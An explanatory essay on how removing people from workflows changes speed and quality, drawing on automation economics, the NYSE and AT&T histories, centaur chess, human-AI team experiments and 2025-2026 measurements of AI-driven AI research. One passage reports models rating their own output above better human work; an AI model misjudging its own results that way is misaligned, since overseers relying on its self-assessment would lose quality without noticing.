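To test the model, the researchers used two collections of workflows. The first covers the tasks of more than 850 occupations in a US government database. The database doesn't record the order of the tasks, so a language model supplied it. The second contains 13,482 steps from 525 groups of business processes, in the order in which practitioners perform them. The researchers used records of conversations with the chatbot Claude to identify which tasks people already give to AI. In both collections, these tasks occur in unbroken runs far more often than would be expected by chance. When similar steps appear in different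 workflows, AI is more likely to do them where it also does the neighbouring steps. And among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, people use AI for fewer of those steps when they are scattered.

This fits chaining, but it doesn't show that firms automate in leaps. The data are a snapshot, so they don't show when any firm reorganised. Neighbouring steps may go to AI together simply because they are similar or use the same files. The researchers also count checked and unchecked AI work together, so they can't tell a real chain from a series of steps that people check separately.

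Passing work between people also takes effort, because the next worker has to find out what the last one did and why. In the longer run, firms can redraw jobs to avoid these handovers, and Demirer and colleagues find that better AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) argues that smooth technical change usually shifts tasks between jobs gradually, but that reorganisation is abrupt when the number of jobs changes or when firms introduce standard interfaces between jobs.

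### What people do with the time they gain

When a machine takes over a task, the worker who did it has more time for other tasks. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study the consequences in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines have not taken over. The qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the rest. (The paper's title refers to the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.)

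A made-up example shows how this can lead firms to automate several tasks at once. Suppose a worker has three hours for three tasks. A task reaches a quality of 0.6 if she spends at least an hour on it, and 0.9 if she spends all three. The table gives the quality of the product.

| Quality of the machines | Machines do no tasks | One task | Two tasks | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
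| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When machines have quality 0.5, automating one of a worker's three tasks makes the product worse, because an extra half-hour on each of the other two doesn't help. Automating two makes the product better, because the worker can then do the third properly. The firm therefore automates nothing until machine quality reaches about 0.49, then automates two tasks at once, even if the machines have been improving smoothly.

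The third task stays with her much longer. Machines have to reach 0.9 to take it over, because they are now competing with somebody who does nothing else. Human work on the last task is therefore at its best just before machines replace it. Quality doesn't change on the day she leaves, which favours the gradualists. But her task takes three hours, so a customer who cares about the wait would notice her departure immediately.

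Gans and Goldfarb, like Growiec, find that labour income can rise while automation is partial. Measures that count how many of a worker's tasks AI could do would then overestimate how many people it displaces.

### Work that trains its replacement

The people who do the remaining tasks may also speed up their own replacement. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which doing a task produces data, such as call transcripts or legal files, that make machines better at it. Each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine.

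Whether machines eventually take over every task depends on how easily one task can substitute for another (σ). When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, which generates the data that machines lack and helps them take over those tasks. When tasks are close substitutes, buyers can switch to the goods that machines make well, and machines may never get enough data on the neglected tasks to take them over. The threshold is σ = 1/η, where η measures how strongly more data raises machine productivity. If η were 0.5, machines would take over every task in the long run for any σ up to 2.

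That result assumes that data from one task are useless for every other task. If data from each task help automate similar tasks, and data from those help automate others, automation can spread through the whole economy whatever the values of σ and η. It may spread very unevenly, with a few closely related activities automating fast because data from each help automate the others, while people still do nearly everything else.

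Even on the way to full automation, firms automate the last tasks slowly. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share of tasks eventually falls as a power of time. If it fell as 1/t, for example, people would do 10 per cent of tasks after 10 years, 1 per cent after 100 years and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. At the constant rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business, each tenfold reduction would take about 134 years. People keep the last tasks in this model because machines, though able to do them, would be more expensive. If investors keep adding machines, however, growth becomes explosive within a finite time while wages stagnate.

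In the model, machines keep improving at a task after people stop doing it, because machines' work produces data just as people's work does. A machine that does more of the task than people ever did will therefore also improve faster. This is plausible for a driverless car, which can record every mile. It's less plausible for drafting contracts, where the useful data may be a lawyer's corrections to the draft. A firm that removed the lawyer would lose those corrections, and might do better to keep a few lawyers partly as teachers. Because the model treats human and machine data alike, it may overestimate how easily machines improve on their own.

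### The stock exchange: from nine seconds to less than one

Until late 2006, specialists handled most orders on the New York Stock Exchange. Each specialist ran the trading in particular shares and had to complete every trade by hand unless the customer had asked for automatic execution. That option had existed since 2000, but only for orders of up to 1,099 shares with a price limit, and customers could use it only once every 30 seconds. Between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007, the exchange introduced its Hybrid Market, which raised the maximum order size to a million shares and made automatic execution the normal procedure.

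*The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) compared 500 stocks on the exchange with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, a rival that did not change its system at the time.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to complete an order, largest companies | about 7 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| Average time to complete an order, smallest companies | 37 seconds | 16 seconds |
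| Share of trading by people on the floor | 15% | 11% |
| Average size of a trade | 376 shares | 290 shares |

For orders to buy or sell at whatever price was available, the wait in the largest companies' shares fell further, from nine seconds to less than one. The revised study, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011), reports a fall from ten seconds to less than one. In this kind of work, using a machine cannot make a person as fast as the machine, and removing the person from the handling of orders made execution roughly ten times as fast.

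Trading became slightly more expensive. The effective spread, which is roughly what a customer loses by buying a share and immediately selling it again, rose by almost 10 per cent for all but the smallest companies, an increase of about 53 cents on $10,000 of shares. Hendershott and Moulton attribute this to the decline of the trading floor, where people who dealt with each other every day could punish anyone who exploited private information. They could not do this when orders were anonymous. The effect on prices is less clear. In their 2007 draft, Hendershott and Moulton found larger price swings within five-minute periods and no change in efficiency, but in the published version they found that prices contained less noise.

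Removing people does not always raise costs, even on the same exchange. In early 2003 the exchange replaced the price quotes that specialists had entered by hand with automatic ones. Hendershott reports in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* that trading by computer programs increased as a result and that the spread narrowed for large companies. Specialists had apparently added value by completing trades, but not by typing in quotes.

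Hendershott and Moulton found no significant change in trading volume over the 20 trading days after the tenfold increase in speed. The nine-second wait had evidently not been holding people back very much. Somebody who bought shares once a month gained almost nothing from faster trading, but a firm whose strategy required trades in several shares at the same moment could gain more from the speed than it lost to the wider spread.

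Floor traders' share of the volume had long been falling, from 70 per cent in 1990–91 to about half in 1999 and just over 20 per cent by June 2006. The jump in speed came late because the exchange's own rules had kept most orders away from the automatic system, although faster trading had been possible for years. One reason the exchange gave for changing those rules was a new federal regulation that protected a market's quoted prices only if customers could trade on them automatically.

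After the change, people no longer handled most orders, but specialists still ran the auctions at the opening and close of trading. When a price moved too quickly, the system switched off automatic execution and returned trading in that share to the specialists. This happened about 1 per cent of the time in the period just after the change.

### The telephone company: ninety years for one job

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by hand. In 1889, an inventor produced a mechanical switch that could do this. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why the change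 took so long.

Several of the usual explanations for slow automation don't fit AT&T. It was the largest company in the country, had plenty of capital, and made its own equipment. It also had a strong motive to automate, because manual switching got harder as the network grew. Each new subscriber adds a possible connection to every existing one, so a network of 1,000 lines has about half a million possible connections and one of 100,000 lines has five billion. In the big cities switchboards became bottlenecks, service got worse, and the company needed more and more operators. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators were over half of its workforce. Its managers had known about the limits of manual switching since the 1900s, when they were already testing machines to replace it.

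According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the obstacle was that nearly everything else in the business had grown up around the operator. Changing how calls were connected affected equipment, prices, accounting, billing and relations with customers, so the company had to adapt both the machines and itself before the two worked together. A small task can be hard to automate if many others depend on it, as tends to be true of a bottleneck. That dependence gave the company a reason to replace the operator, but also made the operator difficult to replace.

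This explains the first three decades better than the next six. Even after AT&T had learned how to make the change, mechanical switching was profitable mainly in large markets, because its main benefit was to slow the growth of costs as the network became more complex, and small towns had little of that complexity. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that mechanical switches replaced operators in over half of the network between 1920 and 1940. The rest was converted only after the machines improved or the towns grew.

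A single exchange could still change abruptly. Santa Catalina switched to dialling at midnight. Across the country, the same change took nearly 59 years, an average of less than 2 per cent of the network a year.

AT&T is only one company, and an unusual one, because regulators controlled its prices and it faced little competition. This could have weakened its interest in saving labour, although Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation favoured investment in machines, since the company could use that investment to justify higher charges. They also note that hybrid seed corn and antibiotics spread quickly because they required few other changes. An AI system that reads and fills in the same forms as a clerk may also spread quickly, but one that makes the forms unnecessary would require wider changes, as the telephone switch did.

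### Why a jump in one process can vanish in the total

Even a complete change to a small process has little effect on the economy. If a process that accounts for 1 per cent of all costs becomes free, total output rises by about 1 per cent. Li and colleagues estimate that automating visual work wherever doing so saves money would replace less than 4 per cent of American labour, measured by wages, even if every firm shared the same systems.

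Faster work also does not always increase output. At the stock exchange, trades took a tenth of the time, but there were no more shares and, as far as anyone could measure at the time, no more trading.

Workers removed from one process usually find work in another. Automatic dialling eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but it did not lower overall employment among the young women who came of working age afterwards. More of them worked in offices, restaurants and other services, according to Feigenbaum and Gross. The change was drastic for the operators who lost their jobs, though it barely affected total employment. Ten years later, they were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

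Differences in when firms reorganise also smooth the economy-wide total. Demirer and colleagues prove that firms which each reorganise in sudden steps can add up to an economy that follows one of the usual smooth production formulas, with σ below 1. In their model, no single firm can replace one kind of labour with another once it has chosen its arrangement. But firms differ in how well they use AI, so they cross the threshold for reorganising one after another as AI gets cheaper. The proof requires that firms differ only in this respect and that the differences follow a particular pattern. It does not establish how smooth the total will be.

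The smoothing would fail if many firms crossed the threshold together, or if a few organisations did most of the work. AT&T was one company, but it had to install machinery town by town. The stock exchange had to change software and rules, and it moved nearly nine-tenths of its shares to the new system in December 2006. Frontier AI research resembles the exchange because a handful of companies do most of it on computers they control. If removing the last human step made one of those companies much faster, the average would rise noticeably because there are so few others.

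## Comparisons of people, machines and mixed teams

Christiano expects that people will be adding only a little to a process by the time they leave it. Testing this requires scores on the same task for people alone, machines alone, and both together. Chess has the longest record of such scores, and since about 2020 researchers have run many controlled experiments on other tasks.

### How programs passed the best chess players

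Chess programs reached the level of the weakest human players by 1957 at the latest, according to AI Impacts, and took another forty years to beat a world champion in a match. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, lists the main contests between people and programs, including these:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | Garry Kasparov | 0 out of 2 |
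| 1996 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5 out of 6 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz, on a phone | A tournament field | 9.5 out of 10 |

Chess programs were roughly level with the best players from 1997 to 2003 and clearly ahead by 2006. If people were useful only for their skill as players, they could not have helped a program after that.

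### Teams of people and programs

In "freestyle" tournaments, entrants could use any help, including several computers at once. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three computers won a large freestyle event that year. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, far below the 2500 required for the grandmaster title, yet they beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Two Hydra machines, of the kind that beat Adams decisively that year, failed to reach the quarter-finals.

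Two years later the teams' lead was much harder to see. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the 112 entrants in a June 2007 qualifying tournament let their program play alone. So did five of the ten who qualified, so programs alone qualified roughly in proportion to their share of the entrants. A program running on 32 processors came first. None of the grandmasters qualified, so whatever people were adding wasn't mainly skill at chess.

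The pace of play also mattered. In 2006, four of the eight finalists in a faster event were programs playing alone, and the organisers then lengthened the games to give people more time for analysis. In 2007, many players wanted even longer games, mainly for the same reason.

The evidence on move quality is similarly mixed. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by programs alone. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for avoiding serious errors. The comparison is rough and could err in either direction, because the programs in the comparison group often had more time and some freestyle entrants were themselves programs playing alone.

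The best head-to-head data come from the 2014 Freestyle Battle, in which entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a human–machine team or let the program play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against programs alone, drawn 59 and lost 13, scoring 56 per cent of the points. Teams had the advantage of the white pieces more often, and giving each colour equal weight lowers their score to about 54 per cent.

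On the rating scale used in chess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76 per cent. A score of 54 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 30 points, and over 96 games luck could account for all of it. Against one private program that ran on unusually powerful computers, teams had no lead, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses.

Nickel lists what people still contributed in 2014. They decided which positions deserved more computing time, compared programs that disagreed, and steered the opening towards positions where the other program was weak. Most of their advantage came from the opening: 20 of the 24 wins were with White. People also hurt their teams by taking time to operate the programs, entering wrong moves, and interrupting calculations that would have found a better move. A program playing by itself could use all of its opponent's thinking time.

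A human–engine team called Intagrand won that tournament, with 20.5 points from 29 games (The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014)). Three years later a program, Zor, won a similar event. One participant calculated ratings for everyone after 20 rounds, which are recorded in a forum thread (Ozymandias and Steamhammer (2017), in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*). Zor was rated 2600 and the best regular team 2589, a gap equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the points. The participant thought Zor had been lucky in its opponents. But the calculation also excluded mouse slips, which are errors that come from having a person enter the moves.

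Some entrants in 2017 switched between playing as a team with the program and letting it play alone, so the same person's results can be compared with and without control of the moves. Of the nine who played at least four games each way, four had higher ratings as a team and five had higher ratings when the program played alone. The average difference was almost zero. The individual ratings are very noisy, because each is based on a handful of games that were nearly all drawn, but there is no sign in them that people were still helping.

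So people remained useful for roughly a decade after programs overtook the best players. By the end they added very little, as Christiano's premise predicts. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) notes that a program has since replaced people even in choosing between programs that disagree.

### Correspondence chess today

People stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how a player could still beat strong opponents in 2017 by preparing an unexpected move that programs of the time undervalued. Programs based on neural networks have since removed most of that advantage. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which began in 2020, with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's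 clerical error.

Championship results now give almost no information about which player is better. In Edwards's final, 119 of 136 games were draws, according to an article reposted on Slashdot. In the next final, which ended in August 2025, 126 games were draws, and the other ten were wins only because one of the players died. Ten people share the title, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Tani (2026) reports that by August 2026 the players had finished 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, says that around 98 per cent of games in many tournaments are draws and describes a trial of a new scoring system that would distinguish between the players.

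These draws do not prove that people add nothing, because most experts believe chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Once programs play nearly perfectly, a brilliant helper and a useless one get the same result. Work such as research or engineering has no such ceiling, so people might keep contributing there for longer than they did in chess. But they might instead stop sooner, because freestyle players were enthusiasts who had practised with their programs for years, and few workers have that much experience with any one AI system.

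### Experiments on other tasks

The largest summary of controlled experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so a typical result for the combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of results for the better of the two. The combination did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so AI usually improved people's results.

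The sign of the effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one experiment, on sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it override good advice and accept bad advice.

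Part of the average shortfall may be an artefact, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which makes the combination look worse by comparison. The combination did worse by 0.27 on decisions. It did slightly better, by 0.19, on creating things such as text or images, but that difference was not statistically significant. There is much less evidence on creative work, although such work is closer to research than choosing between two labels is.

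More recent studies have tested large language models, especially in medicine. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, Daniel McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 302 difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The lists included the right diagnosis in 34 per cent of cases when doctors worked unaided, 52 per cent when they used Google's medical model, and 59 per cent when the model worked alone. Doctors who used the model would therefore have done better on average by submitting its list unchanged.

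Ethan Goh and colleagues found the same pattern in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 doctors. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, only slightly more than the 74 per cent scored by doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, but the researchers had written its instructions carefully, while the doctors using it had to write their own.

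In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage five patients, which involves weighing risks as well as naming a disease. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points, and they took about two minutes longer per case. With its help, they scored 0.9 points below GPT-4 alone, with a confidence interval from 9 points below to 7 points above. The doctors may therefore have raised GPT-4's score, lowered it or made no difference.

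Involving people without medical training lowered the results much further. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of ten medical situations. Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they received the full description. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they liked. Real patients have to describe their own symptoms, so a clinic could not simply remove them from the conversation and would need a model that asks better questions to recover the lost 60 percentage points.

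People compare more favourably with machines in forecasting. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions, and found no significant difference in accuracy. GPT-4 and Claude 2 then improved their forecasts by 17 to 28 per cent after seeing the median human forecast, so people still contributed information. Averaging the human and machine forecasts, a fixed formula that let neither side overrule the other, worked even better.

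The evidence for programming is less direct. Trials usually compare programmers who have AI with programmers who don't, and don't test the AI working alone. They can therefore show whether AI helps programmers, but not whether a programmer using AI still does better than the AI alone.

The tasks in all these experiments are shorter than most real work. A case takes minutes, the person usually sees the AI's answer before deciding, and nobody has a chance to reorganise the work. Researchers usually measured quality and seldom speed or cost. The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and far more capable models have replaced it. Doctors probably contribute less to such written cases when the models are better, but we can't infer from that what a doctor adds over months with a patient, or what a researcher adds over a year-long project.

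### What changes when the person leaves

The results fall into three patterns. In the first, the person still improves the team's results, as in sorting birds or in the freestyle chess tournaments of 2005. A firm will then remove the person only if the savings in time and wages are worth more than the lost quality. By 2014, removing the person from a chess team would have lowered its rating by about 30 points, which a slightly better program could have made up.

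In the second, the person adds nothing measurable, as in the 2017 chess tournament and perhaps in the second trial with GPT-4. Removing the person changes only speed and cost, not quality, but that change can be large. Doctors who used GPT-4 in the first trial spent nearly nine minutes on a case. If the model alone needs ten seconds, removing the doctor makes the work about fifty times faster.

In the third pattern, the person lowers quality, so removing them improves it. Christiano expected people's contribution to shrink towards zero but not to become negative. The meta-analysis suggests that it often does become negative once the AI is better than the person.

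The improvement in quality then depends on how long people stay past that point. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's mistakes but also makes 5 per cent of its correct answers wrong, and these rates stay the same as the AI gets better.

| AI's error rate alone | Error rate with the reviewer | Effect of removing the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14% | Errors rise by 43% |
| 10% | 9.5% | Errors rise by 5% |
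| 5% | 7.3% | Errors fall by 31% |
| 1% | 5.5% | Errors fall by 82% |

The reviewer stops being useful when the AI's error rate falls to about 9 per cent. If the firm removes the reviewer then, quality doesn't change. If it waits until the AI's error rate is 1 per cent, removing the reviewer immediately cuts errors by four-fifths. A reviewer who learned to trust the AI more as it improved would do less harm, so removing them would cut errors by less.

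The effect can be much bigger in long projects. If a project needs 50 such decisions and any uncorrected error ruins it, an AI with a 1 per cent error rate succeeds 61 per cent of the time alone and only 6 per cent of the time with the reviewer. This overstates the difference, because real projects offer later chances to catch a mistake, but it shows why experiments on single decisions may miss most of the gain from removing people. Such experiments may also miss most of what a good supervisor adds by noticing early that a long project is going wrong.

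A firm may not know when that point has passed. During the trial, the doctors who scored below GPT-4 could not tell that their changes were making its answers worse. Finding out means comparing the doctors' results with those of the AI working alone, and a hospital that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis never makes that comparison. It could keep its reviewers for years, believing they were a safeguard. The rule might still be sensible if reviewers catch rare but disastrous mistakes, which barely affect an average score.

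Programs playing correspondence chess without people would be much faster, though probably slightly weaker. The 33rd correspondence championship took nearly 33 months. At the pace of the 2014 freestyle tournament, programs alone could play all the championship's rounds in about 60 hours, roughly 400 times faster. This speed has been available for years, but there has been no demand for it because nobody needs a chess championship to end sooner.

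## Measurements from AI research and mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Faster AI research is worth a great deal, whereas nobody wanted faster correspondence chess. The leading developers compete to release the best models, and during 2025 and 2026 they gave those models a growing share of the work of building the next ones. If taking people out of a process speeds it up sharply, these companies should be among the first to notice.

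### How much of the work machines do

The companies measure their automation differently. The figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026).

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by its model, Claude | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
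| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Hours that OpenAI's agents run for each hour its researchers work | Under 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, August 2026 |

The share of code written by Claude is the best known of these figures and the least informative. By then the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, the rise from which Kwa estimated σ. If Claude wrote four-fifths of that code, the remaining fifth was 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. Other software generates some of that remainder, so people are probably typing less code than they used to, but the share could have reached 80 per cent even if they were typing just as much.

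OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The remaining human steps have begun to slow the rest, as the bottleneck argument predicts. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. The company has since partly automated review with a tool that reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's website.

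Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. At rates of 64 and 20 per cent, a model that made every choice would beat the researcher more often than not only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were bad.

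### Trials and surveys

In a controlled trial that METR (2025) ran in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. METR also tried an AI agent on a few of the same tasks. Its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR later began a second trial, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. According to METR (2026), many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied, and it could not reliably measure how much time developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by then than it had a year earlier. Such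 trials will probably get harder to run, because they need people who are willing to work without AI.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but their results are less credible. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI had made their work about three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027, a smaller increase than in the previous year. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

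Anthropic's employees gave higher estimates. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

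### Longer tasks and lower standards

METR also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. For years this length doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every 3.5 months according to *METR Time Horizons*, and every four according to Anthropic. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that.

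Those three models give little evidence that progress sped up as AI took over the coding. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, when Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. But three models from one company can't establish a trend, and METR is running out of difficult tasks for its tests. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

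Work that passes such a test may still not be usable. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, estimates that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) tested this more directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two have similar scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings.

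These results look much like the gradual handover that Christiano expected, in which machines attempt the whole job before they can do it well. But the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that let them judge their own results would lose quality without noticing, which is a good reason to have a person check the final output for now.

### Is AI research speeding up?

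All these measurements concern tasks or people. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether AI progress itself had sped up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, staff and computing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

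The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors'.

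Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own public account was also incomplete. In an August report, it stated that AI had sped up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

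Epoch AI found that an index of the best scores from any developer grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Models were writing very little of the leading developers' code when this acceleration began. Epoch AI links it to models that reason at length before they answer and to more reinforcement learning. A new technique can therefore speed up progress by about as much as METR measured, even without automated research.

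Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the recent acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The parts Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for that guess.

There is also some doubt about whether the jump was a single rise in capability or a lasting increase in the rate of improvement. From Anthropic's public models alone, one can argue that capability rose once, when Mythos Preview arrived, and then improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend.

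### Does the gain grow as the human share shrinks?

These figures could in principle test the bottleneck argument. If AI did a share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would give the following overall speeds.

| Share done without people | Speed of the whole | Gain over the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 26% | 1.35 | 34% |
| 51% | 2.04 | 51% |
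| 76% | 4.17 | 104% |
| 99% | 100 | 2,300% |

Anthropic went from the first row of the table to the second between March and August 2026. The curve is nearly flat over that range and only steepens later, so even a perfect measurement of speed would have been weak evidence for or against the bottleneck argument. The table also shows that work done without people can't explain a doubled pace by itself. If AI caused the doubling, it did so mostly by helping people with work they still directed.

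Employees' estimates have risen more steeply than the figures in the table. The median answer at Anthropic in March was fourfold, and by the autumn staff were informally reporting about twelvefold, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The rise is consistent with a gain that grows as people do less of the work. But the two figures come from different enquiries, and the models had improved in the meantime, which would have raised the estimates even if people's share of the work had stayed the same.

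Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks it would take a large speed-up of researchers to explain even a doubled pace of AI progress. Some of that progress comes from more and better computers, and that contribution has not accelerated, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better software takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, researchers have to become four to nine times as fast, the square of the software gain. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, Cotra suggests they now have to become about ten times as fast.

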